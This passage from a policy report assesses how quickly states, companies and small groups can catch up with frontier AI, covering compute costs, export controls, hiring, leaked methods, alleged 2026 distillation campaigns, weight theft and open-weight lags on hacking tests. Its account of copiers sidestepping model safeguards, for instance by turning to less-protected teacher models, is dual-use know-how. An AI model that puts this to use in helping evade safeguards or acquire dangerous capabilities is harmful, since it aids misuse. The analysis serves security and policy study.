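where C is now the compute used, adjusted for better methods. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Returns to compute diminish steeply, and halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much.

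They then compare two developers that both start with budgets of $1,000. One keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods that improve by a factor of 2.8. With these figures, the gap between their losses widens for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero as both approach the floor. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

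On the same figures, the poorer developer's lag in time grows by about 0.93 years for each year the frontier advances. Its gap in loss still shrinks, because each additional year at the frontier reduces loss by less than the one before.

This matters only if loss tracks something people care about. Gundlach and colleagues show that scores on a standard multiple-choice exam would follow a similar pattern, but that the leaders would stay ahead for longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. When they grouped real models by the cost of using them, the best cheap models were catching up with the best models overall. When they instead used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap looked constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from trial and error or from machine-generated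 data, because such models are no longer just approaching the limits of human text.

A year later, three of the same researchers helped to narrow the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On measures without a limit, it generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly. Otherwise the leaders keep an advantage, and it may keep growing.

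The same two models can look nearly equal on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose a task has many steps and failing any one of them ruins it. A model that fails each step 1% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while a better model that fails 0.5% of the time has an even chance of finishing one of about 138 steps. On single steps the models score 99% and 99.5%, so the weaker one appears to have caught up, but the better one can finish tasks twice as long with the same chance of success.

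Fogelson and colleagues use chess as an example. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a small budget is enough to beat humans, but a larger one may still be worth having to beat other chess programs.

Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon takes a fixed level of capability, so small developers may eventually train models that can do it. Other dangerous uses depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, or on adapting faster than an active defender, and leading developers may keep their advantage in those.

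The proofs concern the long run and give no dates. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may pull ahead for a substantial period even on measures where the gap eventually closes. The proofs assume that at least some progress in chips and methods continues to reach everyone. Methods that favour large training runs would widen the gap in the meantime but would not change which measures it eventually closes on.

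### What a published training cost leaves out

People who claim that developers with small budgets have already caught up often cite DeepSeek-V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost about $5.6 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips.

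That price covers only the final run. It leaves out the experiments that led to the design, any failed runs, the researchers' pay and data preparation. For a company that owns its chips, pricing them at an hourly rent also understates how much money it needs up front. These omissions are large for frontier developers in general. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model.

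The budget B in the waiting-time formula should therefore be what an actor can spend on the final run. If a firm has $1 million and needs $800,000 of it for staff, data and experiments, its B is $200,000. At a g of 4.2, it waits about 1.1 years longer than if it could spend the full amount on the run. A firm that copies a published design can skip some of the experiments, but it still needs people who can make the design work.

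DeepSeek's saving is also a poor guide to the general trend. It used about an eleventh of the chip hours that Meta did, and if five months of progress explained the whole difference, the chip time needed would be falling roughly 300-fold a year. The two companies made different design choices, and Meta may have used its chips less efficiently. The case is good evidence that an experienced team could train a strong model with far less chip time than its rivals used, but not that a newcomer with $6 million could do the same.

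### Who can turn money into chips

The formula assumes that anyone with money can buy compute at the going price. This is doubtful for large training runs outside the United States and China, because those two countries hold about 90% of AI compute.

The cost and time needed to build infrastructure matter little for small training runs, because their developers can rent computing power from a cloud company. A frontier developer needs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power supply at 130 to 180 megawatts, although those figures come partly from a consultancy. New power infrastructure can take years to build, so a government that suddenly gets the money may still have to wait for the electricity.

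Several governments have found the money for large AI projects. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to spend over $100 billion. The European Union wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while a single American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

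These programmes still depend heavily on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index of the projects by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. About 70% of the projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The Emirati campus will use American chips under American export conditions. Most countries aim lower and adapt published models to their own languages and needs, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs single-digit millions of dollars per model. They conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to developing frontier AI independently.

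They also write that a determined state can always build last year's model. Under the formula, with g at 4.2, a state can match a year-old $300 million model for about $71 million, which is well within the means of many governments. That covers only the final run, and the state would also need the chips and a team able to use them.

The United States has used export controls to limit other countries' access to chips. In October 2022 it tightened controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later extended them to other countries that might pass chips on to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a wider scheme that would have favoured 18 close allies, barred almost all exports to countries under arms embargoes and capped how much compute other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main requirements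 took effect.

Such controls work partly by raising the price of compute for the countries they target. Suppose a state has the same $300 million as the leading company but pays three times as much for each unit of compute, because it has to use worse chips or go through middlemen. It would reach the leader's level about nine months late. If the controls also kept its chips from improving, so that only better methods lowered its costs, the delay would be a year. Controls that limit the number of chips a state can get at any price could delay it longer, but the formula doesn't capture that.

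Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that chip controls delay a rival but do not stop it from gaining abilities that have a natural ceiling. The controls could maintain a lasting gap where more capability always brings more advantage. Josephson adds that a rival with little compute will also struggle to discover and test methods that only work at scale, though it can still make progress with other methods. People who say chip controls "don't work" because a rival eventually matched some older model are therefore judging the controls by a goal they could probably never have met.

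### Pooling compute over the internet

Actors without a large cluster could try to combine many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several of its data centres. Large companies already do this, partly because no single site has enough power, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute their own machines, with no central body in control.

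Methods that reduce communication between machines have made both more practical. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites then combine what their copies have learned. Newer methods let them do this far less often, sometimes cutting communication by a factor of 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. During one decentralised run, which trained the model INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

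By mid-2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had pre-trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips spread across different continents. Prime Intellect, which made INTELLECT-1, had raised about $20 million and Nous Research about $50 million, so small firms could clearly do this. Their models did worse on tests than others of a similar size, though the companies were mainly trying to show that the method worked. In 2025 Prime Intellect refined a reasoning model, INTELLECT-2, in the same way. It appeared to do worse than the model it started from, but Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether decentralisation was the cause.

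Decentralised training lets people combine their budgets, but it doesn't reduce the compute a model needs. At a g of 4.2, one person with $1,000 would wait 8.8 years to train the $300 million model. A thousand such people together would wait 4.0 years, if they lost nothing to slow connections or mismatched machines. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful method the volunteers develop and apply it to far more chips. Pooling may suit open projects better than criminal ones, because a gang recruiting a thousand strangers will find it hard to keep its plans secret.

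## Checking whether know-how and models can be hired, copied or stolen

An actor with the money and chips for a large training run also needs know-how, much of which is public. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, and a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method for training a model on human preferences. DeepSeek has published detailed technical reports on its models. A competent team could build a decent language model from this literature, though probably not a frontier one.

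Papers leave out most of the work behind a good result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and that some know-how exists only in the minds of a few researchers. Failed experiments are especially hard to learn about from outside. Researchers know which settings failed, at what scale, and how to spot the failure early, but their papers give only the settings that worked, so a newcomer has to repeat many of the failures.

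Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, about ninety times the $5.6 million quoted for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same chips serve many projects, but the final run was clearly a small part of what the company needed.

An actor that lacks know-how can hire people who have it or learn their methods through leaks. It can also avoid needing some of that know-how by imitating or stealing a finished model. Which of these it can do depends heavily on whether it is a great power, a company or a small group.

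### Hiring people who have done it

Hiring is probably the quickest legal way to get know-how. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven colleagues, who between them had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The company released its first chatbot, Grok, that November, and in 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, about Chinese companies distilling American models, names Grok 4, released in July 2025, among American frontier models. xAI began with experienced researchers, soon had billions of dollars, and reached the frontier in about two years.

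DeepSeek developed more of its know-how at home. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which already owned about 10,000 suitable chips. He has said that he hired mainly recent graduates and young researchers from Chinese universities. Roughly 200 people contributed to V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, about 17 months after it started and after several weaker models. People who had never worked at an American laboratory could evidently learn to train very strong models. But they had plenty of chips to practise on and, if the accusations discussed below are right, American models to learn from, so we can't infer from DeepSeek's speed how long learning takes without copying.

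The United Arab Emirates hired researchers, worked with a foreign start-up and rented chips. Abu Dhabi's government set up the Technology Innovation Institute in 2020. In September 2023 the institute published Falcon 180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The paper on the Falcon models has 14 authors, and researchers from LightOn, a French start-up, helped to build the models. Falcon 180B was one of the best open-weight models at the time, but it generally scored below GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Over the next two years the institute released much smaller models. A state with money can thus get a good model within a few years, but keeping up with the frontier takes a much larger, sustained effort.

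All three newcomers succeeded, so these examples probably make hiring look more reliable than it is. A company can also quickly lose its know-how to a richer one. Inflection AI, another American start-up, raised about $1.5 billion and spent two years building up its know-how, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff.

The law does little to stop rivals from hiring a developer's staff for their know-how. California, where several frontier developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival, although taking code or documents is still illegal. Developers can limit what each departing employee knows by dividing research among teams that don't share details with each other. A rival would then have to hire people from several teams to learn the whole method.

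A small group can't follow any of these paths. One experienced researcher's salary would exceed the budget of most such groups, and that researcher's expertise would be in training runs the group could never afford. Few specialists would leave a well-paid legal job for a criminal one, and a group that approached many of them would risk exposure. A small group can realistically find only someone who can adapt a published model, which is a much more common skill.

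### Learning methods through leaks

Methods can also spread without anyone changing jobs. In their July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such methods "algorithmic insights" and argue that they are harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but engineers have to know an insight to use it. An insight may take only a few sentences to explain, and it also turns up in code, slides, messages and conversation. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of it from how a finished model behaves, as they did with models that reason at length before answering.

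Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Experts at RAND's workshop remarked that the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complicated training pipeline is harder to steal, even though each part may matter less.

Someone who obtains a frontier model's weights can use that model immediately, but an insight may improve every model its new owner trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of learning from human feedback. Anyone who had learned the method before it was published could have made each of their own models much more useful. The advantage lasts until other people find the same method or a better one replaces it, which could take weeks or years.

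The insights that matter also differ by class of actor. Methods for refining or prompting a finished model take few resources to apply, so a small team could use them to get more out of a published model. Small groups may therefore gain more from leaks of these methods than from a stolen frontier training recipe.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, each meant to stop operations at the matching RAND capacity tier.

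| Level | Operations it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Ordinary office security, with monitoring of key machines |
| 2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Encrypted devices, need-to-know sharing within teams, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, staff screening and monitoring, a ban on personal devices |
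| 4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, separate staff for the top compartments, possibly housing on site |

A system at levels 1 to 4 should "likely" stop all or most of the matching operations. At level 5, the claim is only that someone "could plausibly" say the system would stop them. The levels are based on a review of past research and the judgements of 20 experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, while most participants from the intelligence world thought it essential against leading states.

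The experts judged that even OC1 attackers, the least capable in the framework, could obtain an insight by some routes, including through former employees, because these routes depend more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A small group could therefore come across a valuable training secret by chance, even if it could do nothing with it except sell it.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, many frontier developers may already follow the practices in levels 1 and 2. If they have gone no further, their methods are exposed to insiders, organised criminals and every capable state. Level 3 would start to slow research noticeably. Levels 4 and 5 might need government help and years of preparation, and a company competing for researchers would find it hard to ask them to give up travel and remote work. So a determined great power can probably learn many of its rivals'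 methods, at least for now.

### Copying a model through distillation

To distil a model, the copier chooses the skills it wants, such as writing software, and collects prompts that require them. It sends these prompts to the teacher, saves the replies and discards poor ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains a student model to produce similar replies.

For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

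−Σ ln p(next token in the teacher's reply),

where p is the probability the student gives to that token after reading the prompt and the reply so far. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 50%, it adds only 0.7. After enough replies, the student tends to answer new prompts as the teacher would.

A developer distilling its own model can see the probability the model gave to every possible token, as well as the text it produced. A paying customer usually sees only the text, so a customer trying to copy the model gets less information from each reply and needs more replies.

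The copier can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, in which the student tries tasks and training makes its successful approaches more likely. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the student's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude score answers against written criteria for this purpose.

Distillation best transfers skills that show in the replies, such as ways of breaking down problems, using tools or fixing code. The student model may also improve in areas the copier never asked about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, from the company's own research, that distillation can help a student reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. If that is right, blocking dangerous questions won't be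 enough to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

Someone who copies a model by training on its answers doesn't gain the know-how to build the next original, and the copy lacks abilities that the prompts never brought out. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memorandum of 23 April also concluded that such copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals.

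Safeguards don't transfer reliably either. Some are separate programs that screen a user's requests, and the student can't learn those by imitating answers. The student might learn to refuse some harmful requests if its training data includes refusals, but whoever trains it can leave the refusals out.

### The accusations of 2026

American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a very large scale in 2026. OpenAI wrote to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries against its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It accused three companies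 in February and seven in September. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic sent to lawmakers between those two accusations.

| Company | February | June letter | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | None | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | None | Over 23 million, May to July |
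| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None | No count |
| Alibaba | None | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so we can't add them.

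The exchange counts are evidence of very heavy use, but they also overstate how many new training examples the companies obtained. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers its answers. The two companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may have served only to answer the customer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

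In an advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also said Z.AI had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

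Some details in the advisory don't match the models' release dates or Anthropic's own reporting. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both American models came out after mid-2025, months after V3 and R1. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, which may explain part of the list. The agencies also claim that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, not Moonshot.

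The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September.

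China's government rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in its early training data. American developers also face complaints that they trained on other people's work without permission. This supports Tian's point that distillation is common, but it doesn't show that the accusations are false.

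The evidence that Chinese companies used American models heavily is fairly strong. Anthropic traced the traffic using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies, and matched some accounts to particular researchers. OpenAI, Google and the American agencies describe similar activity. But all of these accusers have an interest in the outcome, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls it already supported. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, said such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

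The evidence about how much the copying helped is much weaker. Measuring this would require training the same student model with and without the American outputs and comparing the results, which only the accused developers could do. The traffic figures therefore support the claim that the developers copied, but not the claim that they couldn't have got the same results without copying.

### What a copier still needs

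The copying itself appears to be cheap, on a rough estimate. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of useful output, the total would be 151 billion tokens, which would cost about $3.8 million at an assumed price of $25 per million. Uren reports that resellers in China's grey market charge 70% to 90% less than the official price, which would reduce the cost to between $0.4 million and $1.1 million.

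Training on those tokens would also be cheap for a company with a suitable student model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.8 million chip-hours. One pass over 151 billion tokens would take roughly 1% of that, or 28,000 chip-hours, and cost about $57,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Anthropic argues that distillation at scale still requires advanced chips. On these figures, the chips matter more for building a strong student model than for training it to imitate another model. They also matter for reinforcement learning, because the student has to generate many attempts at each task. An actor without the chips to build a student can start from a published model, and restricting that actor's chip supply would do little to prevent this.

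The copier also needs capable staff to choose useful prompts, filter out bad answers and check that the student model has improved at more than the tests. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that an experienced team ran the operation. Zhipu's researchers tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, found that its safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American one with weaker protection. Because a copier can choose whichever strong teacher model is least protected, one careful developer cannot stop distillation.

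Small actors can use the same technique with far less data. If 1,000 examples are enough to refine a capable student model, the prompts would be hard to notice in ordinary traffic. A small firm could do this for a narrow business task. A criminal group with one competent engineer could try it too, but the result would depend mostly on how good the published student model already was. Downloading a model that a large company has already distilled would usually be easier and give a better result.

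### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief an exact copy, including abilities that distillation would miss. RAND's earlier report sets five security levels for weights, which correspond to the five capacity tiers. An amateur would struggle against level 1. Level 3 should usually stop a crime syndicate, but a standard operation by a leading cyber power could plausibly defeat it. A top-priority operation by such a power could plausibly defeat level 4, and even level 5 is not guaranteed to stop one.

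Few small groups can mount operations above OC2, so most could steal weights only from a developer below security level 2. The exceptions are large criminal syndicates and groups with a willing insider, which RAND puts in OC3. Among states other than the United States and China, some run OC4 operations and others could do no more than a capable criminal gang. A company could pay for industrial espionage at OC3, but it would risk prosecution and might have to hide the origin of every product it built on the stolen model.

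A great power has the machines and engineers to run many copies of a stolen model. A poorer state might be able to run a few, while a criminal group might have to rent servers from a company that could notice what the group was doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights reveal some of the methods behind a model, but the thief would still need the data and know-how to train its successor.

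A stolen model becomes less useful for competing at the frontier as soon as its developer trains a better one, but it may stay useful for years in an attack that needs only a fixed level of capability. If a state's stolen copy leaked, a criminal group might get weights it could not have stolen on its own.

### Which routes are open to each class

These ratings assume that an actor is trying to reach the frontier or get close to it, except where a cell mentions published models.

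| Class | Hiring | Leaked methods | Distillation | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China as states | Open, mainly through domestic developers | Open; can get and use most of them | Open through domestic companies | Plausible up to level 4, uncertain at level 5; can run copies at scale |
| Companies at the frontier | Open; the main route for catching up | Open; can use them at once | Open, but adds little for the leader | Plausible up to level 2; legally very risky |
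| Other states and large companies | Open with large sums and about two years or more; staying at the frontier is harder | Useful to those with enough chips | Open to those with a strong student | Plausible up to level 3 for leading cyber states, level 2 or below for most others |
| Small firms and funded research groups | A few specialists at most | Mainly methods for adapting published models | Open for narrow skills, using a published student | Mostly closed without an insider |
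| Small groups and individuals | Closed for frontier training; might find someone to adapt a published model | Cheap methods for adapting published models | Possible on a small scale, but downloading a model is usually easier | Mostly closed; depends on an insider, poor security or someone else's leak |

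## Measuring how far published weights lag and what it takes to run them

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. This most helps the actors furthest from being able to train such a model themselves, and does little for companies already at the frontier. With training costs falling 4.2-fold a year, a small firm would wait about four years before it could afford to train a model that matches today's frontier, and a small group about seven. If a large company publishes an equally good model in three months, both wait only three months.

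Published weights also give states more secure access than renting a model does, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it needed licences to supply its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and they recommend open-weight models as a partial hedge for states that can't train their own.

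The hedge has two weaknesses. Somebody else decides what to publish and when, and the strongest published models need expensive machines.

### Who publishes the strongest models

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) bases this ranking on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

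The few other companies that come close include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu) in China. In the United States, PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released new open models in October, after Chinese developers had led for most of the year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts only 16 notable open releases, none with a full account of the training data. Perhaps a dozen companies therefore decide what everyone else can download, and the best downloadable model at any time depends on one or two of them.

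Companies' reasons for publishing weights could change. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That is less than a leading model costs to develop, so Z.ai depends on investors who may eventually want it to charge for more of its work.

Moonshot already charges some users. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the K3.1 Pro licence requires a company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such terms matter to hosting companies with lawyers and revenue to lose, but a criminal group can ignore them.

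### What a lag in months measures

Raschka measures a model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released earlier, so its lag at release was 64 days.

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and its score hadn't changed. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one. The lag measured on release day is therefore the smallest that model will ever have, so open models look closer to the frontier on that day than they are on average.

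Earlier releases had similar lags. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175. But the same lag can matter more as models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

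Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months.

A small change in a model's score can change its measured lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). By Raschka's method, K2.6 was at least five months behind. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Some of the error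 probably affects all models alike and cancels out, but we can still conclude very little from a difference of a month or two between published lags.

Mozilla instead measured the lag using METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, and found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as the best open one could.

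In Mozilla's figures, the task length for open models doubled every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, especially if some open models gained part of their ability by distillation from closed ones, so the doubling times are more useful for describing the recent past than for forecasting.

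### Lags in hacking ability

We can't tell from a general index when small groups will be able to download a model that is good at one dangerous task. The best evidence on a single dangerous ability is about hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared open and closed models on two kinds of test.

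The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

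The second test used simulated networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the longer figure because that figure is based on only a few simulated networks. It also warns that the results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

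Other people have measured GLM-5.2 too, so we can see how much the lag depends on the test:

| Measure | What GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| Artificial Analysis general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
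| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The second row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). All six rows describe the same model on the same day, so someone who wants open models to look close or far behind can find a number that supports it.

Part of the disagreement comes from tests that developers can see in advance. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. On CAISI's private test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The mathematics test may also be too easy to separate them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of public and private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It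 adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose versions can perform worse.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar spread. It was five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't at the frontier even at its release. CAISI put its overall lag at about eight months.

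Kimi K3 was a harder test of whether open models were catching up. Moonshot began offering it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later. Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI tested it together before the weights were available. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
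|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full takeovers of the network | None reported | 1 of 10 attempts | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The one full takeover matters because only four publicly released closed models had achieved one before. It shows that an open model can sometimes attack a small, badly defended network on its own once somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier than many real targets.

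In the browser test, the testers gave each model known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked it to build attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never managed the hardest part, which was to run arbitrary code. The best closed models did so for about half the flaws.

An attacker without special access would find the gap between the American models and Kimi K3 smaller than these scores suggest. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The assessment was also preliminary, and it estimated Kimi K3's aggregate hacking score from the browser test alone.

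Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a later figure. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Kimi K3 had been only about three months behind on Artificial Analysis's general index when its weights came out. A claim about cyberattacks in late 2026 should therefore probably use the lag of six to seven months rather than the shorter general one.

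The lag differs for other abilities. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of understanding photographs of half-built furniture. The gap may be small in biology. Zhang reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

### One lag figure for two questions

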